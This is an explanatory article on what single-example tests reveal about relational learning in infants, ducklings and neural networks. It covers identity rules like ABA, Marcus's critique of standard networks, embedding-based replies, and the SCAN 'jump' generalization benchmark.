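# What tests with a single example reveal about whether neural networks learn relations

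## How a one-example test works

A one-example test gives a learner one instance of an abstract pattern, then an unfinished item to complete using the same pattern with different elements. Psychologists use such tests on infants and animals, and machine-learning researchers use them on neural networks, to find out whether the learner has learned the pattern or only remembers the elements in the example. A typical test uses nonsense syllables from an experiment with seven-month-old infants. The learner gets "ga ti ga" and then has to complete "wo fe ?", which is called the query.

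A learner that stored only the string "ga ti ga" has no entry for "wo fe" and has to guess how it ends. A learner that goes by similarity looks for the stored item most similar to "wo fe", finds only "ga ti ga", and copies its ending, "ga". A learner with the rule that the third syllable repeats the first, which psychologists write as ABA, answers "wo".

What the test reveals depends on the query. With "ga ti ?", all of these learners answer "ga", so the experimenter learns nothing. With "ga fe ?", the pure memoriser fails, but similarity and the rule still both give "ga". Even "wo fe ?" is inconclusive, because a learner that always copies the first syllable answers "wo" without using the example. The usual fix is to mix in problems where the example is "ga ti ti", which has the pattern ABB and makes "fe" the right answer to "wo fe ?". ABA and ABB are both identity rules, patterns defined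 only by which items repeat.

Rules and similarity can also predict different answers in tests without repetition. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths built such a test in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021), and Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues adapted it for neural networks in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022). Every item has two features. The learner sees that AX and AW have one label and BW has another, and then has to label BX. The simplest rule that fits uses only the first feature, so it gives BX the same label as BW. BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW, so a learner that relies on overall similarity should split its answers evenly between the two labels. Querying BW would not distinguish the rule from similarity, just as "ga ti ?" does not.

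A relation, such as same, different or next in order, describes how items stand to one another, whatever the items are. A surface feature, such as identity, shape, colour or usual position, belongs to the particular items shown. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) makes much the same distinction between size and mass, which an object has on its own, and "heavier than", which takes two objects. The sequences "dog, cat, dog" and "plane, car, plane" share the same relation but have no significant surface features in common.

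One example never settles which generalisation is right. "Ga ti ga" also fits the rule that the third syllable is always "ga", and the rule that the third syllable rhymes with the first, so the learner that answers "ga" has made no logical mistake. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well, and a one-example test mostly measures that bias. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) test models that take both pictures and text. They report how often a model picks the relational answer and accordingly treat the figure as a bias, where others would call it accuracy.

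### Where the example sits

Most tests of language models put the example in the input, where researchers call it an in-context example. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, give a network five tokens (units of text, each standing in for a syllable here). Three tokens form the example and two form the query, and the network has to predict the sixth. The network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed throughout the test, so anything it takes from the example exists only in its activity during that run.

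The example can also go into the training set, where it changes the network's weights, and the input at test time then contains only the query. An animal has an experience once before the experimenter tests it. Nobody can freeze the animal's synapses between the exposure and the test, so it is hard to say whether it is more like a network trained on the example or one given the example in its input.

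Whether a model can reverse a relation depends a good deal on whether it gets the facts in its input or through training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, though not strictly with single examples. They used invented facts about invented celebrities, with the name always before the description, and checked whether the model could go from description back to name. With the whole set of facts in its input, the model was nearly perfect. After further training on the same facts (fine-tuning), it scored close to zero, because it always preferred names that it had been trained to predict during fine-tuning. The gap was smaller for nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

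Chan and colleagues found a different kind of split with the BX query. A transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) that learned the labelled items through its weights always answered by the rule. When the items came in the input instead, another such transformer divided its answers evenly between the two labels, as pure similarity predicts. Chan and colleagues then trained a transformer on sequences where only the rule gave the right label, and it applied the rule to new examples in its input. So training data can override the architecture's apparent bias toward similarity, at least in this small setting. A 70-billion-parameter language model trained on ordinary web text fell somewhere between the even split and the rule.

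A one-example test gives the learner one example per problem, but a network has usually had a lot of practice before the test. In *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020), the network sees one complete row of pictures per problem and has to finish a second row, but in most conditions it has first practised on about 10,000 such problems. Li and Webb's networks practise on two million prompts in some experiments and five million in others. This practice is a form of meta-learning, which means training on many small tasks so that the network becomes good at learning a new task from few examples. It works because the symbols change from problem to problem, so remembering them does not help.

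Large pretrained language models are trained on more text than any person could read, but they can be tested without practice on the task. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gives them between one and ten ABA or ABB examples. Children also bring prior experience to such tests. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, think it reasonable to regard infants and animals as "pretrained" by their perceptual experience and by evolution. Still, this does not easily explain the difference in how many examples children and standard networks need. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, put the number at fewer than about 20 for young children learning a relational task and thousands for standard networks.

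### What is new in the query

"New" can mean several things, and a network may pass on one meaning and fail on another.

The mildest test uses a new combination of familiar symbols. For example, a network is trained on "ga ti ga" and "li na li", then tested on "ga na ga". Each syllable is familiar, as is its place in the pattern. Many tests that sound stricter are of this kind. Li and Webb draw fresh tokens for every prompt, but the network has been trained on all of the vocabulary they draw from. Wessel's prompts use words from a list of 72,000 entries. The words are arbitrary only in that no text would string them together, and each one is very familiar to the model.

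A reversed-role test puts familiar symbols in roles they never filled during training. Suppose that in all the practice problems "ga" and "wo" only ever filled role A, and "ti" and "fe" only ever filled role B. The network could then solve the problems without comparing any syllables. It could copy the first syllable of the query if the example ends in an A-type syllable, and the second if the example ends in a B-type syllable. For "ga ti ga, wo fe ?", this gives "wo", which is correct. When the roles are swapped, the example becomes "ti ga ti" and the query becomes "fe wo ?". The example ends in "ti", so the network copies the second syllable and answers "wo", but the rule requires "fe". Li and Webb build their reversed-role test on this principle. The test is harsh because a network with the wrong solution gets the items systematically wrong, which is worse than guessing.

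A test can also use unseen symbols, which appeared nowhere in training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the minimal case with a network that learns that AA and BB are "same" and that AB and BA are "different", and then has to judge CC and CD. The paper generalises such problems to what it calls template tasks. Webb and colleagues vary the severity of the test in their picture problems by withholding 0, 50, 85 or 95 of 100 images from training, then testing on the withheld ones. When no images are withheld, the test only rearranges familiar ones.

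When a test uses unseen symbols and the network has to produce the answer, it may have to output a symbol that was never the right output in training. This difficulty has little to do with relations. Multiple choice avoids it, since the network only has to indicate the position of the correct option. Two tests with the same rule and equally new symbols can therefore differ a lot in difficulty.

### The networks and their codes

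A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple units joined by weights. Gradient descent sets the weights. It calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error on the training examples, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The backpropagation algorithm computes these directions efficiently.

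Syllables must be encoded as numbers before a network can process them. The oldest method is the one-hot code, which gives every symbol its own input unit. With four syllables, "ga" is 1000, "ti" is 0100, "wo" is 0010 and "fe" is 0001. Geiger and colleagues point out that if "wo" never occurs in training, its unit is always zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights that lead out of it. At test time, the signal from "wo" passes through weights that still have their random starting values, which makes the output unpredictable. This failure comes from the code, and even a network that had learned the relation perfectly for the other symbols would show it.

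An embedding represents each symbol as a list of numbers spread over many units, and every symbol uses all of them. The numbers may be random or shaped by earlier training. An unseen symbol is then a new pattern of activity on units whose outgoing weights have all been trained, which gives the network at least some basis for generalising. Geiger and colleagues argue that the negative findings in the earlier debate about networks and identity rules resulted directly from one-hot codes.

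The simplest architecture is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a stack of fully connected layers in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. No two connections share a weight. Battaglia and colleagues call its relational inductive bias "very weak" because nothing in the architecture specifies that the first and third positions hold the same sort of thing. Yet an MLP can represent sameness exactly. Take two symbols with the two-number embeddings (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂). Geiger and colleagues give a network with four hidden units that compute a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂, b₁ − a₁ and b₂ − a₂, with every negative result set to zero. The four results add up to |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|, which is zero when the symbols are identical and positive otherwise. This works for any symbols. Most disputes about MLPs are about whether gradient descent finds these weights or some set that works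 only for the training symbols.

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every location in the picture, so what it learns about an edge in one corner also applies in the others. The drawback is that each unit in the early layers covers only a small patch, so only later layers can compare two distant objects.

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time, applying the same weights at each step and carrying forward a summary of what came before. To answer "wo", it has to keep "wo" in that summary while it reads "fe". The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a common version with learned controls over what to keep and drop.

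A transformer compares every item of the input with the others. At each position, its attention layers compute one vector to search with, one to be matched against and one that carries content. The match between two positions is the inner product of the first position's search vector with the second's matching vector, and each position collects content from the others in proportion to how well they match. People expect this to help with relations because the comparisons can show which positions hold the same symbol. A three-by-three table of ones and zeros that marks the matching positions in "ga ti ga" is identical to the table for "wo fe wo". With one-hot codes, the entries in that table are the inner products between the raw inputs. Boix-Adserà and colleagues point out that the table stays the same however one relabels the symbols, and that it contains everything a problem of this sort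 requires. A standard transformer, however, applies learned weights to the inputs before comparing them, so training has to make those weights suitable for producing the table.

Architecture is only one source of inductive bias. Battaglia and colleagues list others, including the order of the training data, artificial variation of the data and the optimisation algorithm. When one network passes a test and another fails, the two often differ in several of these ways at once.

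### Chance levels and controls

In Webb, Sinha and Cohen's picture problems, guessing scores 50% on the same-different task (judging whether two items are the same or different), which has two options, and 25% on the identity-rule task, which has four. The baseline is less obvious for free answers. Li and Webb's network chooses from a vocabulary of up to 10,000 tokens, so blind guessing can score as low as 0.01%. But a network that has learned only to repeat one of the two query tokens is right half the time, because the two rules are equally common, so 50% is the better baseline for most purposes.

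One way to find the real baseline is to remove the example. Wessel did this with Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google. With no example, the model gave the ABA answer to 1% of the queries and the ABB answer to 8%. One example raised these to 17% and 57%. But a model that was applying the rule would do about equally well on both patterns, and part of the 57% may only reflect a tendency to repeat the latest word.

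A preference for one answer position can also look like knowledge. Some open models favour the answer "A" whatever the question, so Minegishi and colleagues run every trial in both orders and average the two, which gives a model that always says "A" a score of 50%. They also rotate the made-up word that labels the examples. Their task is a relational match-to-sample, in which the model chooses the option whose items are related in the same way as the sample's. The other option reuses the sample's objects but breaks the relation. A score far below 50% therefore means that the model consistently chooses the familiar objects, while a score near 50% can come from a model with no preference.

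Other controls rule out shortcuts, which are ways to get the right answers without the ability being tested. In relational match-to-sample, a well-known shortcut is to match large arrays of icons by how varied they look, which an animal can do with no grasp of "same" or "different". Webb and colleagues therefore use pairs. Pattern length can also reveal a rule, so *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses six rules that are all four items long. It also fills them from two word lists with no words in common, so that "cat dog dog cat" has its counterpart in "oil pig pig oil". For material that a language model might have seen before, Lampinen and colleagues substitute nonsense words. Their wrong options are statements that are true of something else in the data, so the model can't find the right answer just by picking a familiar phrase.

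Even a well-controlled score applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained small models on coloured-grid puzzles, then changed the grid size while keeping the rule. Performance fell sharply. Accuracy at the original size had not shown whether the models had learned a rule that transfers or had only fitted the grids they trained on.

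## Infants, ducklings and the first neural network models

The strings "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" come from an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues. They argued that infants can learn identity rules and that the popular neural networks of the time could not. The dispute that followed was still going more than twenty years later.

### Infants and syllables

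In the first experiment, 16 infants, about seven months old, each listened to roughly two minutes of synthetic speech. Every string an infant heard had the same pattern, ABA for some infants and ABB for the others. The syllables ga, li, ni and ta always filled role A, and ti, na, gi and la always filled role B. Each of the 16 possible strings played three times, so most infants heard 48 strings before the test. Tests that give only one example have borrowed these syllables and much of the experiment's logic.

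The test used only new syllables. "Wo fe wo" and "de ko de" follow ABA, while "wo fe fe" and "de ko ko" follow ABB. Infants can't complete a string on request, so the experimenters measured how long each string held their attention. A light flashed on one side of the booth, and once the infant looked at it, a loudspeaker behind the light repeated one string until the infant had looked away for two seconds or until 15 seconds had passed. The infants looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when the string broke the pattern they had heard before and 6.3 seconds when it kept the pattern. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when the string broke the pattern.

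The infants had never heard the test syllables before, so memory for particular syllables or statistics about which syllable tends to follow which can't explain this result. But the infants could have learned a pattern of voicing. The consonants in "wo fe wo" go voiced, unvoiced, voiced, as do those in a few of the training strings, such as "ga ti ga". In a second experiment, therefore, all the training syllables began with voiced consonants, so they held no information about how voiced and unvoiced sounds alternate. The result was much the same (7.35 seconds against 5.6, and again 15 of 16 infants).

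Infants could still have passed both experiments by noticing only immediate repetition, because ABB contains two identical syllables in a row and ABA does not. The third experiment therefore compared ABB with AAB, which both contain an immediate repetition. All 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern, on average for 8.5 seconds against 6.4 for the familiar one. Marcus and his colleagues admitted that an infant who ignored the first syllable could tell these two patterns apart. That infant would still have to notice that two syllables it had never heard before were the same.

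They concluded that infants extract "algebra-like" rules about variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third", quickly and from little input. The looking times support only the narrower claim that the infants could tell a familiar pattern from an unfamiliar one in new material, because no infant had to supply the missing "wo".

Later studies of infants and repetition rules have had mixed results. In *Marcus et al. (1999) revisited*, Geambașu, van Renswoude and colleagues first tried to extend the experiment, then to replicate it closely. A later, larger replication with 96 infants in four laboratories found no difference in looking time between the two kinds of string. So it is uncertain whether seven-month-olds can learn such rules. Adults certainly can, so the argument about networks is still worth taking seriously.

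### Ducklings and pairs of objects

Experiments with ducklings come much closer to a true one-example test. Soon after hatching, a duckling becomes attached to a moving thing it sees, normally its mother, and follows it. This is called imprinting, and it needs no reward. In 2016 Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik of the University of Oxford used imprinting to test whether a duckling could learn a relation from one pair of objects.

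*Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning* (Wright and Kelly, 2017) reports that each duckling spent 25 minutes with a single pair of objects moving around a circular arena, then 30 minutes in the dark, then 10 minutes with two new moving pairs. In an example from *Ducklings make way for abstract thought, Oxford study finds* (Akpan, 2016), the duckling first sees two red pyramids and later has to choose between two red spheres and a red cone with a red cylinder. A duckling that remembered only what a pyramid looks like would have no reason to prefer either pair. Other ducklings began with two different shapes, and another set of trials used colour instead of shape.

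The researchers tested 47 ducklings on shape and 66 on colour. Akpan reported that three-quarters preferred the pair with the familiar relation, but the count was 77 of 113, or 68%. If the ducklings had chosen at random, 56 or 57 would be expected to prefer that pair.

Animals that learn the same distinction through rewards need far more practice. Wright and Kelly trained monkeys and pigeons on pairs made from eight pictures. Training took 3,000 to 4,000 trials, and the animals then performed at chance on new pictures. They did as well on new pictures as on the training pictures only once the training set had grown to 128 pictures for monkeys and 256 for pigeons. Clark's nutcrackers, members of the crow family, scored 66% on new pictures after training on the first eight. So variety in the training data matters for animals too, and species differ in how much they need. The tasks are not equivalent,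 though, because a pigeon has to give one response to "same" and another to "different", while a duckling only has to follow whichever pair attracts it.

Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, contrasted the ducklings, which could transfer sameness to new objects after a single example, with neural networks that could not do so after hundreds of thousands of examples.

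By then the duckling result was in dispute. In *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, Hupé (2017) reanalysed the published data with a method he considered more robust and concluded that his results called the finding into question. Jan Langbein and Birger Puppe objected that many ducklings had approached the two pairs more or less at random, so their movements were not evidence of a preference. Martinho told Gizmodo that he and Kacelnik were confident in the result and would soon repeat the experiment with some changes prompted by the critics.

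If the ducklings learned something, it may not have been the relation between the objects. Two identical objects make a more symmetrical, uniform display than two different ones, and a duckling could respond to that difference without comparing the objects. *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, a review that accepts the finding, even describes the pair as one stimulus with two halves.

Martinho-Truswell (the Martinho of the 2016 study), McGregor and Kacelnik acknowledged this possibility in *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity* (2019) and tested whether ducklings can imprint on variety itself. They showed ducklings a series of three cubes, either each in a single colour or each with a mixture of colours on every face. Of the 12 ducklings that had seen mixed cubes, ten preferred a new mixed cube in the first test, but the preference had disappeared by the fifth. The 12 that had seen single-coloured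 cubes did not differ significantly from ducklings that had seen no cubes. A preference for variety could therefore explain why ducklings raised on "different" pairs chose different ones. It is a weaker explanation for the preference for "same" in the original study, but groups of 12 are too small to settle that.

Relations in time have given weaker results. In *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings*, the ducklings showed only a slight, inconclusive bias towards a familiar interval between sounds. When one option consisted of duck calls, they chose the calls, even if the interval was unfamiliar.

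If the 2016 finding holds up, newly hatched ducklings prefer the relation over the particular objects. They have seen almost nothing, so this inductive bias would have to come mostly from evolution. A network with random starting weights has no such inheritance apart from its architecture.

### Why a standard network fails

Marcus had a general argument that the usual networks could not do what the infants seemed to do. In its simplest form, an MLP with four input units, a hidden layer and four output units is trained to copy four-digit binary numbers. The training set contains only even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary, so the network learns pairs such as 0010 → 0010, 0110 → 0110 and 1000 → 1000. Given 1111 after this training, most people would answer 1111, but the network outputs 1110.

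The input side fails in the same way as a one-hot code does with an unseen symbol, and the rule by which gradient descent changes weights shows exactly why. For the weight from an input unit to a hidden unit, the change at each step is

Δw = −η · δ · x

Here x is the activity of the input unit, δ is the rate at which the error grows as the hidden unit receives more input, and η is a small fixed step size. The fourth digit of an even number is 0, so for the fourth input unit x is always 0, and the product is 0 however large the error is. (Some training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step. The weights from this unit then fade towards zero, which teaches the network nothing about copying either.)

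The output side fails for a different reason. For the weight from a hidden unit to the fourth output unit, the change is

Δv = −η · (o − t) · h

where o is the output, t is the correct answer and h is the activity of the hidden unit. (This is the form for the error measure that people normally use with yes-or-no outputs.) The correct answer is always 0, and o is somewhere between 0 and 1, so o − t is always positive. Every step therefore lowers the weights from whichever hidden units are active. If the output starts at 0.5, the hidden unit's activity is 0.8 and the step size is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.04. The output unit's bias, a constant that it adds to its input, falls in the same way. After enough steps the fourth output is close to 0 for any input.

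When the network is given 1111, the fourth input unit turns on for the first time. It sends arbitrary signals through its untrained weights to the hidden layer, and the network has not been trained to turn those signals into a 1, so the last output digit stays at 0.

The network's output is consistent with its training data, because "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits every even number as well as "copy all four digits" does. It fails on odd numbers because each digit has its own weights, so learning to copy the first three has no effect on the fourth. If the architecture used one shared weight to copy every digit, training on the first three would be enough for it to copy the fourth. Including odd numbers in the training data would also solve the problem. The failure therefore depends on the architecture, the encoding and the training data together, and changing any one of them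 can remove it.

Marcus and his colleagues applied the same reasoning to syllables. They simulated the infant experiment with a simple recurrent network that was trained to predict the next syllable and used a one-hot code for both input and output. The input units for "wo" and "fe" had never been active in training, and training had pushed their output units towards zero at every step. The network could not distinguish strings that followed the pattern from strings that broke it.

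Marcus and his colleagues also considered a network that codes syllables by phonetic features, such as whether the consonant is voiced. It might pass the first infant experiment by memorising the sequence voiced, unvoiced, voiced. It would fail the second and third, because the features that distinguish the test syllables did not vary in training. Their conclusion applied to a popular class of networks, and they mentioned that a less popular design, with explicit machinery for variables, might succeed. Boix-Adserà and colleagues later turned the core of the argument into a theorem.

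Huang, Huebner and Willits (2022) separate the two failures in *Generalization and Transfer Learning in Neural Networks*, using experiments with pictures. They trained a network with one hidden layer to name the shape, size and colour of a small figure on an 8 × 8 grid, where every background pixel had the value 0. When all the training figures were in one half of the grid, the network became perfect there but stayed at chance in the other half, where its input units had never been active. In another experiment, they spread the figures over the whole grid but left out one of the nine shapes. The network then scored 0% on the name of the missing shape, which is worse than guessing, because it had been trained never to give that name. It still named the missing shape's colour and size perfectly, because the input and output units needed for those answers had all been trained.

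### Prior training that transfers

One reply to Marcus is that the network does learn the rule and only lacks a way to express it. Jon Willits argued this in 2013, again using a simple recurrent network. According to Huang and colleagues, he found that the recurrent weights, which carry information from one step to the next, encoded patterns of alternation and repetition. Strong negative weights to the output units for the new syllables kept these patterns from affecting the answer. With a little training on the new syllables, the network learned strings much faster if they followed the old rule than if they broke it. A network that had only memorised links between particular syllables should have learned both at the same speed.

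The picture experiments gave a similar result. After training on one half of the grid, some networks needed fewer than 100,000 further trials to name shapes perfectly in the other half, while networks without the earlier training needed at least 600,000. The faster networks could keep the later part of their solution and only had to connect the new pixels to it.

This is good evidence that networks learn something more general than a list of inputs and outputs. But the network still fails at first, as Marcus had predicted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it has no mechanism for automatically attaching new items to what it has learned. Such a mechanism would be close to what Marcus meant by a variable. He and his colleagues had already objected to a related model from 1995 because it needed correct examples in the new vocabulary, which the infants had not needed.

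It is also unclear whether the network transfers sameness. Willits's explanation is that it learned a category of A syllables, a category of B syllables and the order in which the categories come. It would then only need to work out which category each new syllable belongs to. But knowing that an A syllable comes third is not enough to predict which one. After "wo fe", both "wo" and "de" would fit the category, but only "wo" fits the rule.

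### A different code for the symbols

The other main reply changes how the inputs are encoded. Geiger and colleagues accept Marcus's argument for one-hot inputs and extend it to encodings with a separate yes-or-no unit for each property. With this kind of encoding, a network that has never seen a circle has learned nothing from its "circle" unit. But they reject the further conclusion that networks need built-in operations on symbols. Their networks use random embeddings, and the test symbols never appear in training.

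In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 100 units on pairs of symbols. Half the pairs contained two identical symbols and half contained two different ones, and no pair was repeated. Each symbol was represented by an embedding of ten numbers. The network's accuracy on pairs of unseen symbols rose above chance almost immediately, but it needed more than 1,000 examples to become nearly perfect. It learned faster when the embeddings had first been trained to encode a few arbitrary yes-or-no properties, comparable to "is blue" or "has four sides". These results come from the best of many combinations of settings, so a typical network of this kind may do worse.

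The MLP also learns something slightly different from identity. The sum of differences described earlier is zero only when two symbols are identical, but to give a yes-or-no answer the network has to set a threshold, and it treats any pair whose sum is below the threshold as the same. Geiger and colleagues prove that no network of this kind can avoid the problem entirely. Such a network's outputs change smoothly with its inputs, so if it firmly accepts a pair of identical symbols, it must also accept some pairs that are almost identical. Two symbols with random embeddings are rarely that close, so the test doesn't reveal the difference.

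The second experiment returned to ABA. An LSTM was trained repeatedly on all 380 ABA strings that can be made from 20 symbols, and on no strings that broke the pattern. In the test, it received one unseen symbol and had to produce a different symbol and then the first one again. A standard language model has a separate output unit for each symbol, so it would fail this test for the same reason that the fourth digit stays at 0. Geiger and colleagues therefore had the network produce a list of numbers, and took the symbol with the closest embedding as its answer. With this change the network succeeded, but only after tens of thousands of training examples, long after it had learned the training strings. Adjusting the embeddings beforehand did not help this time.

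The hardest task was hierarchical equality, in which the network sees two pairs and has to say whether they have the same relation. The answer is yes if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. The psychologist David Premack had suggested that this ability might depend on language. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) show that an MLP can represent the task, using an example with hand-chosen weights in which each symbol is a single number. The first layer finds the size of the difference within each pair, d₁ and d₂, and the later layers compute |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂). The result is positive when exactly one difference is zero. It is zero or negative when both are zero or neither is, unless one difference is more than 199 times the other.

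In the experiments of Geiger and colleagues, an MLP with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples to learn the hierarchical task, and one with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000, or more than 10,000 with adjusted embeddings. The researchers then took a network that had learned only simple equality and used it three times, once on each pair and once to compare the two hidden-layer results. This network performed above chance with no training on the hierarchical task and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. Chimpanzees have shown a comparable effect, succeeding at the hierarchical task after training on simple same-different judgements and failing without it.

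The reused network performed worst when both pairs were "different". This could be because its hidden layer mainly records how the two symbols of a pair differ. Two "different" pairs usually differ in different ways, so their hidden-layer results wouldn't match even though the relation is the same. The researchers also supplied the most important step themselves by deciding that the network should classify each pair first and then compare the classifications.

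These experiments counter the strongest version of Marcus's claim, that such networks cannot learn identity at all from examples. They also weaken the argument that an infant who succeeds must have symbols in its head. Geiger and colleagues point out that bees can learn identity relations too, and that if every success implies symbols, the theory can't explain why some of these tasks are so much harder than others. But the change in how inputs are encoded makes the test easier, since nothing in these experiments corresponds to a digit that was always 0.

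The milder test may be the more realistic comparison with infants, since a new syllable is made of sounds that resemble familiar ones. The amount of practice is less realistic. Geiger and colleagues note that people in such experiments typically get dozens to hundreds of examples, far fewer than their networks required. The LSTM also learned ABA as a fixed pattern stored in its weights, so it did not have to infer the pattern from an example. Given "ga ti ti" and then "wo fe", nothing in its training would lead it to switch to ABB and answer "fe".

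## Learning a new verb from one use

A person who learns the verb "to dax" can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice", because "twice" means doing an action two times, whatever the action is. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether neural networks can do this. They put the single example of the new verb in the training set, so the network has to learn the verb by changing its weights and then use it in commands it has never seen.

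### Commands and actions

The test, called SCAN, uses an artificial language of 13 English words. The network translates each command into a sequence built from six actions. "Walk" becomes WALK and "turn left" becomes LTURN. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat whatever they apply to. "Opposite left" puts two left turns before the action, and "around left" produces a left turn followed by the action, four times. "And" joins two commands in order, while "after" puts the second command first. The grammar allows 20,910 commands.

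The correct output for "jump opposite left after walk twice" is WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. "Walk twice" gives WALK WALK, "jump opposite left" gives LTURN LTURN JUMP, and "after" means that the part following it comes first. Only a completely correct sequence counts, so guessing scores practically zero.

In the "jump" test, the training set contains every command without "jump", plus "jump" on its own, and the test set contains all the compound commands with "jump". A network that has learned "run opposite left after walk twice" therefore only has to put JUMP where RUN would go. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, and the best got 1.2% of the test commands right. When they instead trained networks on a random 80% of all commands, the best scored 99.8% on the rest. So these networks recombine familiar phrases very well, as long as each word has already appeared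 in phrases.

The same experiment with "turn left" as the new command came out quite differently, with a best score of 90.3%. This seems to be because the action LTURN appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP never appears next to another action in training. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, confirmed this by changing the meaning of "jump" to WALK throughout. A transformer then did almost perfectly, even though it still saw the word "jump" only on its own in training.

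Much of the difficulty is therefore in producing the output, as it was with Marcus's even numbers. JUMP never appears in the longer training sequences, and the network learns not to produce it in longer sequences.

### What helps an architecture

Another group's recurrent network scored 12.5%, a little better than 1.2%. It used attention, which lets the network look back at individual words of the command. The first big jump in accuracy came from a convolutional network, which takes in a window of a few neighbouring words at a time. It scored 69.2% in Dessì and Baroni's *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019).

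Dessì and Baroni suspected that a wide window helps because it encourages the network to learn templates. The narrowest windows gave the worst results and the widest the best, though the trend in between was uneven. However, the network had not learned a rule. It got "jump left after walk" right and "jump left after run" wrong, and its errors were spread fairly evenly over all the command words. A network with rules for "left" and "after" would do equally well whether the other verb was "walk" or "run".

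Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, found that a standard transformer scored only 3.4%. Adding two features from the convolutional network raised the score to 43.0%. One is a learned gate that controls how much each attention layer contributes, and the other is a learned adjustment for distance that lets the transformer attend less to faraway words. This probably helps because words in SCAN depend mostly on their neighbours, so a network that ignores distant words has fewer accidental patterns to learn. These scores are for the best settings the researchers found.

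A more deliberate solution is syntactic attention, which Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, designed around a separation between what a word means and where its meaning goes. One part of the network turns each word into a meaning vector without looking at any other word. Another part, an LSTM, reads the whole command and decides which word to attend to at each step of the output. The action at step i depends only on

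dᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ mⱼ

where mⱼ is the meaning vector of word j and αᵢⱼ is the attention it receives. "Jump" has the same meaning vector in every command. Once the network has learned that this vector produces JUMP, it will produce JUMP at any step where the attention falls on "jump".

Most of the 25 runs were nearly perfect but a few scored very low, so the median score was 91.0% and the mean 78.4%. The mean was 84.4% with one compound "jump" command added to the training set, and 100.0% with two. Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network for this task reached 38.3% with eight added compounds and 88.4% with 32. The improvement seems to come from the separation itself, since the score fell to 42.3% when Russin and colleagues let information about neighbouring words into the meaning vectors.

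The method is less reliable than the median suggests. Akyürek and Andreas reran it for *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) and got an average of only 57%, with huge variation between runs. They attribute the difference to failed runs that the original paper discarded. Russin and colleagues mention leaving out runs, but only those that failed to learn even the training commands.

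Akyürek and Andreas's own approach gives the network a dictionary. At each step, the probability of producing action w is

P(w) = g · P_write(w) + (1 − g) · Σⱼ αⱼ L(xⱼ, w)

The first term is the ordinary output of an LSTM. In the second, the network attends to a word xⱼ of the command and looks up its translation in a table L. The learned gate g weights the two terms. To output JUMP in a new place, the network only has to attend to "jump" and look it up in L.

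The researchers fill in the table before training starts. Their simplest rule is to find a word and an action that always occur together, as "jump" and JUMP do after a single example. The network scored 92% on average with this rule, and between 79% and 95% with three other ways of filling in the table. The same LSTM without a table scored 0%.

Building the table by counting matters. In a different test, a ready-made table gave 82%, while one that started blank and was learned by gradient descent gave only 56%. The network could already get every training example right without a good table, so training put little pressure on it to learn one. The idea carries over to real language, at least modestly. In English–Chinese translation, the network learned to translate "Saturn" reliably from one training sentence.

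### Whether "jump" should combine at all

Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, concedes that a learner who has met "jump" only in isolation could reasonably decide that it is a word like "hello", which people mostly use on its own and nobody would use in a phrase like "hello around left". Chaabouni and colleagues make the same point about the answers, since nothing in the training data rules out a plain JUMP as the translation of "jump twice".

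Lake and Baroni repeated "jump" until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations, because scores were even lower without the repetition. It is a stretch to call this learning from one use, and the thousands of solo appearances arguably strengthen the evidence that the word only appears alone. However, Patel and colleagues removed the repeats from the published training set and found that the repetition had made little difference.

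People do combine words they have seen only on their own. In a related puzzle called Colors, invented words stand for coloured circles, so that "lug" means one blue circle and "lug fep" means three. The word "zup" appears only alone, as a yellow circle, and people must work out phrases such as "zup fep". They get 81% of the test phrases right after learning from just 14 examples. The plain LSTM scores 0%, and the one with a dictionary scores 79%. So the preference for combining words is a human inductive bias, which the training data allow but don't require.

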